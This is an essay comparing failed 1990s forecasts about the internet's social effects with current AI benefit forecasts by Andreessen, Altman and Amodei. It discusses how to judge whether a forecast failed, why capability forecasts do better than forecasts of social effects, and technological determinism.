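# What failed forecasts about the internet teach about forecasting AI's social effects

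## What people forecast about the internet, and how a forecast can fail

In the early 1990s a computer network that had served universities and the American military opened to the general public, and many people published forecasts of what it would do to society. They expected it to change democracy, trade, schools, friendship and the mind, mostly for the better. Enough time has passed to compare many of those forecasts with what happened. The heads of AI companies now publish similar forecasts about their own technology, such as longer lives, faster growth and better government. An AI benefit forecast is a public claim that AI will bring a stated social good of this sort. If the internet forecasters went wrong in regular ways, we can check whether the AI forecasters are making the same mistakes. We first need to establish what it takes to show that a forecast was wrong, because much of the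 1990s record is too vague to be proved false.

### From research network to mass medium

The internet's ancestor, the ARPANET, linked four research sites in 1969, and its successors were used mostly by academics and engineers for two decades. Two pieces of software brought the network to everyone else, as Book and Frontani recount in *Forecasting the Internet* (2002). Around 1990 Tim Berners-Lee, at the CERN physics laboratory in Geneva, wrote the World Wide Web, a system of linked documents that anyone on the network could read or add to. In 1993 Marc Andreessen, an undergraduate assistant at the University of Illinois, created Mosaic, a browser that put pictures on the page. Andreessen then took most of the Mosaic team to California, and in October 1994 they released a commercial browser, Netscape, which had 1.1 million users within ten months. In 1995 the American government stopped owning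 the network's backbone. Netscape went public the same year at a price of $28 a share, and trading opened at $70, according to the Elon University researchers who later collected the period's forecasts.

People who wrote in 1994 about what the internet would do to humanity were writing about something that hardly anyone had. Even in the United States, only 3 percent of the public had ever been on the Web, according to the Times Mirror Center's *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations* (1995), a survey of 4,005 people. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, counted 40 million internet users worldwide in 1995, 399 million in 2000 and 1,006 million in 2005, figures that the US Census Bureau reprinted in *Key Global Telecom Indicators for the World Telecommunication Service Sector*. It took until 2017 for half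 the world to be online, according to Our World in Data's *The Internet's history has just begun*. For 2026, ITU (2026) estimates 6.3 billion users, or 76 percent of the world's population.

Most of the forecasters had a stake in what they forecast. Vinton Cerf, who forecast the number of users, had helped design the network. Al Gore, then vice-president, was promoting a national "information superhighway" when he told readers of the *Washington Post* that the merging of computing and communications would rival the replacement of muscle power by machines. Nicholas Negroponte was a professor at MIT, a backer of the new magazine *Wired* and the author of a widely quoted book of forecasts, *Being Digital* (1995). *Wired* had experts write about other experts and, quite often, about themselves, and people in the business thought it a coup to appear there. Investors who paid $70 for a Netscape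 share were also making a forecast, betting on a future for the Web that the company's $17 million of revenue did not yet show.

Some of these forecasts were also plans. Berners-Lee wanted a serious medium for exchanging ideas, and he worried that Mosaic's pictures would clog the lines. Andreessen wanted a mass medium for amusement as well as education. Each could help make his own forecast come true, and Book and Frontani think the published forecasts set an agenda for the inventors who read them. This makes it awkward to treat the forecasts as predictions by people who had no influence on the outcome.

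### The Elon University archive

The main collection of these statements is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, with more than 4,200 remarks by about 1,000 people, all from the years 1990 to 1995. Its model was a study of the telephone. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist, had analyzed 186 old predictions about the telephone in a book of 1983, and in 2000 Lee Rainie, who directed the Pew Internet & American Life Project, suggested to two Elon professors, Janna Anderson and Constance Ledoux Book, that they collect early forecasts of the internet in the same way. Book's study came first and was small: 244 statements from the press of 1993 to 1995. In 2003 Pew gave Anderson more than $30,000 for a larger search, and she started afresh, using none of Book's 244, as Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet* records. (Her center has since canvassed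 living experts, repeatedly, about the internet's future.)

Anderson's team spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" and eight months searching for their names in book, newspaper and magazine databases and the search engines of the day. Sixty-five students each worked several hours on the project. Readers looked for cue words, the most common of which was "will", according to Elon University. They recorded every prediction they found, including those by people not on the list, so the number of names grew from 200 to a thousand. The team included only statements with a clear date. It assigned each statement to one of eight topics and each author to one of eight backgrounds, from "Entrepreneur/Business Leader" to "Advocate/Voice of the People".

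The collection is more useful for learning what people expected than for working out how often they were right. Nobody graded the statements, because the compilers thought it too early to judge most of them. The sample is also not random. It grew out of a list of people whom other writers already considered important, and the compilers say that Negroponte and Bill Gates are over-represented because both wrote whole books of forecasts. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* adds that most of the statements passed through reporters and editors, so some quotations may be wrong or out of context. The collection also stops in December 1995, before the stock-market boom and the forecasts that went with it. If a scholar marked all 4,200 statements, the percentage that came true would depend as much on how the statements were collected as on how well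 people forecast.

### Capabilities, social effects, scenarios and hopes

In 1992 Cerf forecast 100 million American users by the end of the decade, with tens of millions more abroad, and added that such reach "has got to change the way we think about our world." The number is a capability forecast, a claim about what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost or how many people will use it. The remark about our thinking is a social-effect forecast, a claim about what the technology will do to people, institutions or markets. Anyone could check the number in 2000, but it is much harder to say what evidence, and by what date, would have shown that people's thinking had not changed.

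Pool had similarly divided predictions about the telephone into claims about how people would use it and claims about how society would change as a result. Book and Frontani applied his categories to their 244 statements and found that internet forecasters were slightly more likely to talk about use, but the difference was not significant. They also noticed that most of the telephone predictions involved economics, while the internet ones focused on the free exchange of ideas. The second difference may matter more, because Pool thought the best telephone forecasts had come from people who considered the market and the engineering together.

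Other statements in the record look like forecasts but are scenarios or hopes. A scenario describes one possible future without giving it a probability. "The Long Boom", a 1997 *Wired* article that sketched 25 years of prosperity, was a scenario. It is open to retrofitting, which means reinterpreting an old forecast after the event so that it counts as correct. James Cappio, a sociologist, expressed a hope when he wrote in *Wired* that the network's visionary promise would be the possibility of an "Athens without slaves", where people could supply information as easily as they consumed it. Book and Frontani list the sentence as a prediction, and their readers will probably remember it as one.

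A conditional forecast says what will happen if a stated condition holds, such as a new law or a particular way of paying for the service. If the condition is never met, the forecast has not failed, because it has not been tested. This defence is hard to accept when the author states the condition only after the outcome is known.

### What it takes to call a forecast failed

To judge that a forecast failed, we need a date, a measure, a stated confidence and a simple guess to compare it with. Sometime between 1993 and 1995, Negroponte made his most famous guess, that a billion people would be connected to the internet by 2000. This is easy to check because it gives a date and a measure. The ITU counted 399 million people online in 2000, and its count passed a billion in 2005. Negroponte's number was about two and a half times the actual one, or five years early.

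Negroponte called his forecast a guess but gave no confidence level, and a wrong number held with 30 percent confidence is a different sort of mistake from one held with 95 percent. His forecast was too high, but one obvious extrapolation would have overshot by more. The Times Mirror Center reported in 1995 that the number of Americans going online had more than doubled in a year. Doubling the ITU's figure of 40 million users for 1995 every year until 2000 gives 40 × 2⁵ = 1,280 million, but real growth was about 58 percent a year. A different naive method, such as adding a fixed number of users each year, would have missed badly on the low side. Cerf did better than both Negroponte and the doubling method. In 1994 he predicted 300 million users by the end of the decade, which was a quarter too low. His 1992 figures had been about right for America, where almost half the population was online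 by 2000, but far too low for everywhere else.

Negroponte was widely criticized for forecasting a billion internet users, and Book and Frontani attribute this to the fact that he gave a number at all. Most of his contemporaries used phrases like "in the years ahead", which are too vague to be proved wrong.

User counts are the easy case. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the general track record of forecasts that reach ten or more years ahead. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted to know how far to trust such forecasts when making grants. He gave seven reasons why past long-range forecasts teach so little.

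Muehlhauser puts vague wording first on his list. His examples of forecasts that anyone could mark right or wrong include one from 1972, that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and one from 1980, that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. A 1964 forecast that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 sounds like the internet, but it is harder to judge. It comes true in a different decade depending on whether "wide access" means access by thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast promised "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and at nothing else. Even a forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" can't be judged unless someone specifies how accurate they must be.

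Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right figures. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. When researchers checked it, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which started counting at age 15. Internet statistics have a milder version of this problem. The Times Mirror figure covers people who had ever signed on to the Web, while Our World in Data counts anyone who used the internet in the previous three months. Estimates also get revised. In 2026 the ITU raised its estimate of internet users in 2025 from 6 billion to 6.1 billion.

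Long-range forecasters also seldom say how sure they are, or they say only "likely", which makes their records hard to judge. Getting half of one's forecasts right is a good result after claiming 50 percent confidence but a terrible one after claiming 90. Vague words can also mislead, as in a story Muehlhauser repeats from a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but President Kennedy seems to have taken it as encouragement.

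A forecaster can score well by choosing easy questions, and Muehlhauser's fourth complaint is that the old exercises give no way to detect this. Detecting it requires knowing how a crude method would score on the same questions. Tetlock had such a baseline in his long study of political experts, published in 2005. Every question had a fixed set of answers, so he knew that random guessing would get a two-way question right half the time and a three-way question a third of the time, and he could check whether the experts did better. Hardly any other long-range exercise allows this comparison.

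The forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts. Similarly, the writers of the 1990s got publicity immediately, and the people who compiled their forecasts eight or ten years later did not score them for accuracy.

The remaining two reasons limit what we can learn from forecasts even after scoring them. If some forecasters did better than others, it is hard to say why unless the study was a randomized experiment, or something nearly as good. Past forecasters also had different training and answered different questions from the ones that matter to a reader today. Muehlhauser was thinking of his employer's grants, but the worry applies at least as strongly to anyone who draws lessons about AI from the internet.

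He did commission a new count, which shows how scoring can mislead. Mullins was asked to analyze at least 400 forecasts from 17 documents, and treated each one as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, which most people would call close, but Mullins marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55 percent in 1985. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins scored it as 13 years off because the antennas had been in place since 1972.

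None of this shows that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Tetlock has written that his experts' accuracy declined toward chance about five years out, and people often repeat the claim, but Muehlhauser looked up the numbers and found a smaller drop than he had assumed. On Tetlock's calibration scores, the average gap between the experts' stated probabilities and what happened works out at about 15 percent for questions one or two years ahead and about 16 percent for longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead. Only a few ten-year questions had come due by then, and nobody knows whether forecasts that far ahead are good or bad.

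### Selection bias and hindsight

Muehlhauser also noticed that writers who think long-range forecasting is possible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it impossible list a few that failed badly. Both lists can be accurate and still suffer from selection bias, because people remember the forecasts that were very wrong or very right and forget the ordinary ones. Elon's site has a harmless version in its ready-made collections, such as "Brief, Biting Predictions" and "Edgy-Incisive Predictions", which leave out dull, careful predictions.

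Hindsight distorts how people judge the forecasts that remain, because once they know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. Take someone at the end of 1995 who doubted that Americans would ever do much shopping online. The Times Mirror Center had just reported that 8 percent of online users had bought anything online in the month before its survey. Only 32 percent of people who went online said they would miss it "a lot", compared with 40 percent of CD-ROM users who said the same of their disk drives. The doubter was wrong, but he was relying on some of the best evidence he could have had, and a fair judgment of his forecast has to allow for that. Likewise, an optimist who turned out to be right may have had good reasons or may have been lucky, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

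It helps to fix the list of forecasts before looking at the results, so that the misses are counted along with the hits. In 1998 Gallup and *USA Today* asked 1,055 Americans what they expected of the year 2025, and the Roper Center at Cornell University kept the answers. KSL's *Americans in 1998 tried to predict 2025. Here's what they got right* (2025) includes both hits and misses. The public correctly expected that the country would have elected a Black president and legalized gay marriage, but it also expected a woman president and a cure for cancer, neither of which had happened by 2025.

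### Five AI forecasts to hold against the record

The same precaution is available for AI. These five essays are all prominent, and all make large claims about society:

- In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023) Marc Andreessen, the author of Mosaic and now a venture capitalist, forecasts an endlessly patient AI tutor for every child and faster growth in productivity and wages.
- In "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024) Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecasts shared prosperity on a scale that he says is hard to imagine today.
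- Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, forecasts gains in health, neuroscience, economic development, government and the meaning of work; he is the chief executive of Anthropic.
- In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) Altman forecasts that intelligence and energy will become abundant during the 2030s.
- In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) Amodei turns to AI's risks, and to what people must do about them if the benefits are to arrive.

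If critics and enthusiasts can choose from everything anyone has said about AI, a critic will always find a foolish sentence that repeats a mistake from 1995, and an enthusiast will always find a careful one that doesn't. With a fixed list of five essays, the critic has to look for each error in every essay and report which essays avoid it. Amodei's forecast about government, for example, is conditional on democracies keeping their lead in the technology and using it well, so a critic cannot attack it as a promise that AI favors democracy whatever anyone does.

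The three people who wrote the essays on this list are all Americans who run or finance AI companies, so the list can show whether some of the most influential forecasts repeat the old errors but not how common those errors are. The essays also differ a good deal in how far anyone could ever check them. Amodei's claim looks the most exact of the five. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes him as forecasting that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The claim includes numbers, as Negroponte's forecast of a billion did. But the 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, and checking the claim would mean comparing the results with the progress human biologists would have made without AI, which nobody will be able to observe.

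## Predicting the technology and predicting its effects

Vinton Cerf was about right on how many Americans would be online by 2000, but nobody can say whether he was right that the network would change the way we think about our world. People who study old forecasts suspect that we are fairly good at predicting what a technology will be able to do and much worse at predicting its social effects. If so, we should give less weight to forecasts of AI's benefits, even from people who have an excellent record of predicting what the next model can do.

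In June 1994, when the internet forecasts were being written, the Stanford economist Nathan Rosenberg told a conference that people who saw the birth of the telephone, the laser and the computer didn't always imagine their social and economic impact. The future had been "obviously not obvious" to them, he said, according to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*. The historian Jill Lepore later read a set of 1968 forecasts about 2018 and concluded that most of the expected machines had arrived, but with consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) repeats her example of J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, the telephone laboratory. A year before the ARPANET linked its first sites, Pierce described the internet well. He expected pictures,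 texts and the remote control of computers to join the human voice on the wires, on a scale approaching that of the telephone. But he added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess."

### Counting the hits and misses

Rosenberg and Lepore were giving their impressions, but *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) systematically compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and knowledge of the specific field was unrelated to it. Predictions of change were about as accurate as predictions of continuity.

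This is the most direct support for the claim, but it has weaknesses. Wise gave credit to predictions "in the process of fulfilment", so a forecaster could miss any deadline and still get credit. "Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, which could still be small.

Some of the gap may also exist because a predicted effect usually depends on the predicted technology arriving. Suppose that half of the machines a forecaster predicts arrive, and that 60 percent of those have the social effect he predicted. If the effect can't happen without the machine, his effect forecasts come true 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of the time. His record on effects looks much worse than his record on machines, even though he is right slightly more often about the effects of machines that arrive than about which machines will arrive. To measure his skill at predicting effects separately,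 we would need forecasts about the effects of a technology that already exists.

Forecasts of social effects are also hard to grade. In his 1983 study of telephone predictions, Pool had to decide what the telephone had actually done before he could say who had foreseen it. "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction," he wrote, in a passage quoted by American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. It is easy to check how many homes got a telephone, but checking some early writers' prediction that it would defeat crime requires an estimate of how much crime there would have been without it. Pool noticed that the crime forecasts came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts on policing. He was more disturbed by how few serious forecasts or analyses of the telephone's social effects he could find, even from historians and social scientists who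 had the benefit of hindsight. His verdicts on effects, like everyone else's, are therefore judgments based on thin evidence.

The telephone also shows that it can be hard to predict what people will use a machine for. Many of its early admirers thought of it as a way to broadcast. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that carried news, stock prices and parliamentary reports, with concerts in the evening. More than 6,000 people subscribed. The idea was technically sound and customers liked it, but radio later did the same thing better.

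The best-known test of capability forecasts alone uses a list of a hundred inventions and techniques from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn and Wiener thought each item very likely to arrive by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of eight experts graded each item on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). An item counted as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better. About 45 percent passed, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

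Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with no more than half in the other eight fields, which included health, defense and aerospace. Two of the four best-rated forecasts were "pervasive business use of computers" and cheap, high-capacity communication worldwide, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Human hibernation and mining by nuclear explosion were among the worst. Albright attributes computing's better record to steady trends in capability and cost that people could already see in 1967.

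Muehlhauser notes that nobody knows how well other informed people of 1967 would have done on the same hundred items, so we can't tell whether 45 percent is good. Many items were vague ("new techniques for keeping physically fit"), and the judges disagreed most about those. He is more certain that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. They also listed less likely innovations separately, giving them even odds "give or take a factor of five", or probabilities from about 17 to 83 percent. So they must have thought each item on the main list was more than 83 percent likely. Almost everything on the list is a device or a technique, so even their 80 percent success rate in computing doesn't show whether they could have predicted how cheap worldwide communication would affect a country's politics.

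The percentages also depend heavily on who does the grading. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 percent accuracy on 147 predictions. A programmer who later graded the same list, reading each prediction as written, judged 7 percent correct. The programmer also graded other futurists, using Wikipedia's list to avoid choosing them by hand. Of those who could be scored, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10 percent. Dixon saw in 1998 that phone lines were getting cheaper and inferred that homes would have a large number of them by 2005. The price did fall, but people bought mobile phones. Some software engineers and Microsoft executives, who knew their industry in detail, scored far better than the futurists. This seems to contradict Wise on expertise, but the comparison suffers from selection bias because the programmer had picked them from memory as people with good records.

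### What experts said about 2020

The best evidence about internet forecasts comes from experts who made their predictions when the internet was already in daily use, so they mostly didn't have to predict the technology before predicting its effects. Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center and the Pew Research Center have repeatedly asked experts about the internet's future since 2004, and four of these canvassings, conducted between 2005 and 2011, asked about 2020. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, December 2020) compares those predictions with what happened.

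The canvassings were opt-in, and some experts answered several times over the years. The results represent only the people who replied. The four canvassings included a total of 33 questions about 2020, from which the reviewers chose eight topics. One topic covers two statements, so the table lists nine statements.

| Asked in | What 2020 would be like | How experts answered | What had happened by 2020 |
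|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | The network has made the world one social and economic space, and English is so indispensable that it displaces some languages | 57% disagreed | Many language communities were active online, though 61% of websites used English |
| 2005–06 | Virtual reality makes most people in technologically advanced communities more productive than "real world" work does, and many become addicted | 56% agreed | Virtual reality had no common mass-market use |
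| 2005–06 | Networks work together perfectly, and anyone anywhere can have mobile service at extremely low cost | 56% agreed | 93% of people had 3G coverage or better, but only about 54% used the internet (2019), and prices varied enormously |
| 2007–08 | People are much more tolerant, largely thanks to the internet, with less violence, sectarian strife and hate crime | 56% disagreed | The reviewers saw no such advance, and pointed to over 1,000 active American hate groups in early 2019 |
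| 2007–08 | Most well-equipped users spend part of their waking hours linked to augmented or virtual worlds | 55% agreed | Most people did not use augmented reality regularly, and fewer used virtual reality |
| 2007–08 | "Few lines divide professional time from personal time, and that's OK" | 56% agreed | The lines had blurred, above all in the pandemic; whether that was OK is another matter |
| 2009–10 | Using the internet has enhanced human intelligence, and people make better choices | 81% agreed, 16% chose the opposite | Research pointed both ways |
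| 2009–10 | Online cooperation has made governments, businesses and other institutions significantly more efficient and responsive | 72% agreed, 26% expected 20th-century habits to persist | Responsiveness was up in most countries' governments, but most Americans doubted their elected officials |
| 2011 | Technology firms from democracies must follow norms that protect citizens from their governments, or face penalties | 51% agreed, 34% expected firms to oblige autocrats | Neither; some firms helped governments to censor, and some gave dissidents an outlet |

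The three statements about mobile service and virtual or augmented reality did not come out best, though they should have if experts were good at predicting technology and bad at predicting society. Mobile coverage spread nearly as far as predicted, but a gigabyte cost $75.20 on average in Zimbabwe and $0.88 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the majority was wrong about virtual worlds. The majority was roughly right about the social questions of languages, tolerance and working hours. Nine statements that the reviewers picked themselves are too little evidence to overturn Wise, but they do not confirm his view either.

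The wording of the statements also matters. Elon University explains that the questions in the first canvassing, in 2004, were deliberately given many layers to get people talking, and the later ones follow the same pattern. The statement about tolerance, for example, requires tolerance to rise, the internet to be a main cause, and violence, strife and hate crime all to fall. Rejecting such a statement is the safer answer because the whole statement fails if any part does, and two of the majority's three correct forecasts were rejections. Yet the 56 percent who rejected the forecast of greater tolerance were not just being careful. Christine Boese, a digital strategist, had argued in her 1998 doctoral dissertation that online groups withdraw among the like-minded, come out to quarrel, and grow more extreme each time. Later research on polarization gives a more complicated picture than either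 her account or the reviewers' count of hate groups. The experts were therefore not uniformly optimistic, even though 81 percent expected the internet to make people smarter.

The 81 percent figure is the share of experts who agreed that the internet would enhance intelligence, not the probability that it would. An expert who thought this barely more likely than not chose the same answer as one who was certain, so the share could be high even if no expert was confident.

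The interviews that Vogels and colleagues did in 2020 are more useful than the percentages for understanding why forecasts were right or wrong. David Clark, an MIT scientist who had helped build the internet, was "pretty confident" that most users would stay in their own language. He reasoned that it is easier for 1,000 entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. He reached this forecast about society by asking who would have to do the work. Susan Mernit, a former Yahoo and America Online executive, doubted that virtual worlds would catch on by 2020 because they were too far out of the mainstream for many Americans, especially those with little free time. Louis Nauges, an internet strategist, correctly forecast that mobile access would dominate, but he also forecast that most mobile networks would provide at least a gigabit per second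 anywhere, which was far too high. Looking back, he said he had been "more focused on new technologies and less on their impacts on society."

Stephen Downes, of Canada's National Research Council, predicted in the 2009–10 canvassing that by 2020 we would be well into replacing industrial-age institutions with information-age ones. By 2020 he was surprised at how slowly this had gone, but he saw the first signs of it and thought it would take another ten years. He may be right, but we can never show that a forecast was wrong if signs of a trend are enough to extend its deadline.

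### The dispute between Carr and Cascio

The question about intelligence came from an argument in *The Atlantic*. In 2008 the writer Nicholas Carr asked "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" and largely answered yes. He said that easy searching and constant distraction were turning him from a deep reader into a skimmer. A year later the futurist Jamais Cascio replied with "Get Smarter". He accepted that the new media made it harder to concentrate, but saw signs that they were developing people's "fluid intelligence", the ability to make sense of confusion and solve new problems without relying on what one already knows.

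Elon and Pew turned this into a choice between two statements, one ending with the claim that Carr was wrong and the other with the claim that he was right. Carr told the canvassers that average IQ scores would not capture the change, because the internet was shifting people from a contemplative kind of intelligence to a utilitarian one, with "a loss of depth in our thinking." He was asking what happens to sustained reading and reflection, while Cascio was asking how well people handle a problem they haven't seen before. The internet could harm the first and help the second, so the two sides could have agreed on every test score and still disagreed about who was right.

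The evidence by 2020 was consistent with this. Vogels and colleagues cite a 2019 overview in the journal *World Psychiatry* that noted signs of harm to attention, as Carr had feared, but also supported Cascio's view that the internet lets people go beyond the knowledge they have acquired. Carr thought the research had largely vindicated him. He pointed to the work of Adrian Ward, a psychologist at the University of Texas, and to experiments in which the mere presence of an unused phone reduced people's working memory and their ability to solve problems. But these experiments were on smartphones, and his original complaint was about searching and browsing the Web, so counting them as a success for the 2008 article means slightly reinterpreting its prediction after the fact.

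Cascio said that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, and that most futurists had too. They had seen the internet as a technology of the mind, but had treated the mind as only intelligence. "Google (or the internet writ large) may or may not be making us stupid," he said, but it seemed to be making us angry. He thought that if Carr had asked the same question about Facebook, it would be hard to argue that the answer was no.

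Cascio traced the mistake to his focus on blogs and news feeds, which were popular in the 2000s. They mostly made information easier to find, so it was natural to think of the internet as a big library. But people had been using it to talk to each other since before the Web existed, and chat programs had multiplied throughout the 1990s. Cascio thought forecasters should have concluded from this that the internet was mainly for interaction. Getting lost in Wikipedia uses up an afternoon, but a social network keeps interrupting people with messages designed to provoke them. He also admitted that he and others had been wrong to assume it was good that the internet let marginalized groups find each other, because they had forgotten that some groups are marginalized for doing harm.

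What Cascio describes is different from a wrong prediction. The 81 percent may yet turn out to have been right about intelligence, and nobody has shown that they were wrong. Their trouble was that intelligence was the question on the form. A capability forecast usually comes with its question attached, such as how many users, how fast, or at what price. With social effects there is no list of everything that might change, and a forecaster can answer each question sensibly and still miss the effect that people later care about most. No scoring of past forecasts will detect this, since a forecast that nobody made can't be marked wrong. (Whether the internet really has made people angrier or unhappier is a separate dispute, and the evidence is less clear than Cascio implies.)

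### Whether AI shows the same split

AI forecasters have focused mostly on capability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, using language models to write most of the draft. They define AGI roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They distinguish between when AGI first exists, when it spreads into products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. They found that most methods forecast when a capability will first exist, and fewer deal directly with its spread or its effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

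Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too cautious. In a large 2022 survey, the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved their median date for AGI from about 2070, as of 2020, to about 2033 in early 2026. An influential 2020 model of when there would be enough computing power to match the brain gave a date for AGI around 2050, and with newer data it gives one around 2030. None of the predicted dates has arrived, so the changes show only that AI improved faster than the forecasters had assumed. Older forecasts predicted AGI too early, with experts tending to place it 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked.

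Forecasters also disagree widely about particular achievements. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. Either outcome would be consistent with both estimates, so this one event can't show that either group forecast badly. In "The Gentle Singularity", in June 2025, Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could figure out novel insights, but he gave no test of what counts as novel. Amodei wrote in 2024 that what he calls powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so no result in 2026 could have proved him wrong.

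A forecast that extends a trend can be tested sooner than a forecast of when AGI will arrive. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task, in hours of a person's work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. That length had been growing exponentially. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 METR put it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, longer than one would have predicted by extending the trend. But these estimates measure the models' capability, not social effects such as how many programmers have lost work or found more of it.

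A similar test is much harder to find for AI's social effects. The same 2025 panel expected AI to have sizable effects on society by 2040, and its median member compared AI to a "technology of the century". This is an informed opinion, but it can't be checked for another 14 years, and even then two honest judges could disagree about whether it was right. There are early figures on output and employment, but economists dispute what they show. So we don't yet know whether AI forecasters are worse at predicting effects than capabilities, as Wise would lead us to expect, though they have put far more work into forecasting capabilities.

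The five essays differ in how they get from claims about the technology to claims about its effects. Andreessen goes directly from an endlessly patient tutor to children who reach their full potential, as though having the tutor were the same as learning from it. In "The Intelligence Age", Altman asks how we came to the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity. He answers that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, worked and kept getting better with scale, which addresses AI's capability rather than its effect on society. "The Gentle Singularity" gives particular years for what AI systems will be able to do, but only "the 2030s" for most of their effects on our lives. "The Adolescence of Technology" largely avoids the mistake of inferring effects from capability alone, because it makes the benefits depend on what people do about the risks.

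*Machines of Loving Grace* mostly avoids it too. Amodei assumes the capability and then asks how fast each benefit could follow. He lists things that more intelligence can't easily speed up, such as slow experiments, missing data and the rules people make. But his most confident forecasts are about biology and medicine. Kahn and Wiener did very well on computers, yet got no more than half of their forecasts right in some other fields, including health.

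## Technological determinism and the forecast that the internet would spread democracy

J. R. Pierce admitted in 1968 that he could not guess what a worldwide network would do to the world. Many writers in the 1990s thought they could predict the internet's effects from its design. It had no center, worked across borders and let anyone publish, so they expected power to spread out, nations to matter less and dictators to lose control over what people knew. This is technological determinism, the view that a technology's features determine its social effects, regardless of the law or what owners and users do.

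In the strong form of technological determinism, people's decisions don't affect the outcome, so the internet would have to affect politics in much the same way in Denmark, Russia and China. In the weak form, the technology pushes every society in the same direction, but a government can slow the change down or make it more painful. A much more modest claim is that a technology makes some outcomes easier. Mobile phones, for example, make it easier to gather a crowd and easier for the police to find out who was in it. Someone who believes only this more modest claim can expect the internet to weaken one dictator and strengthen another.

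We can find out which view a forecaster holds by asking what they would expect if the laws, owners or users were different. A determinist would expect the same outcome, perhaps a few years later.

### Forecasts of a freer world

Negroponte came closest to the strong form of determinism. He wrote in the epilogue to *Being Digital* that "like a force of nature, the digital age cannot be denied or stopped," and he expected its "ultimate triumph" because it was decentralizing, globalizing, harmonizing and empowering. He thought digital technology could draw people into "greater world harmony." He said this was already visible because academic disciplines and businesses that used to keep apart were now collaborating, but that is weak evidence that countries will get along. In a *Wired* column the same year, he compared closed societies to Wang and Data General, computer makers whose closed systems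 had been their downfall. He wrote that overly hierarchical societies would "erode" in the same way and that "the nation-state may go away." Elon University's database includes both passages.

A *New York Times* article judged Negroponte's book the most optimistic among its contemporaries, but the book does contain some hedges. Negroponte conceded that bits cannot feed the hungry and that computers cannot settle moral questions. He also wrote that governments fifty years on, in 2045, would be "both larger and smaller". It is hard to think of a result that would contradict that forecast.

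John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" in February 1996. He told the governments of the industrial world that they had no sovereignty over the network and no means of enforcement that its users had reason to fear. He too called cyberspace "an act of nature". He wrote that China, Germany, Singapore, the United States and others were putting up guard posts against "the virus of liberty", and forecast that these would work only for a short time. He was protesting against an American law, signed that day, that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down the main part of the law in 1997 as unconstitutional. Internet users in China could not rely on their constitution or courts for similar protection.

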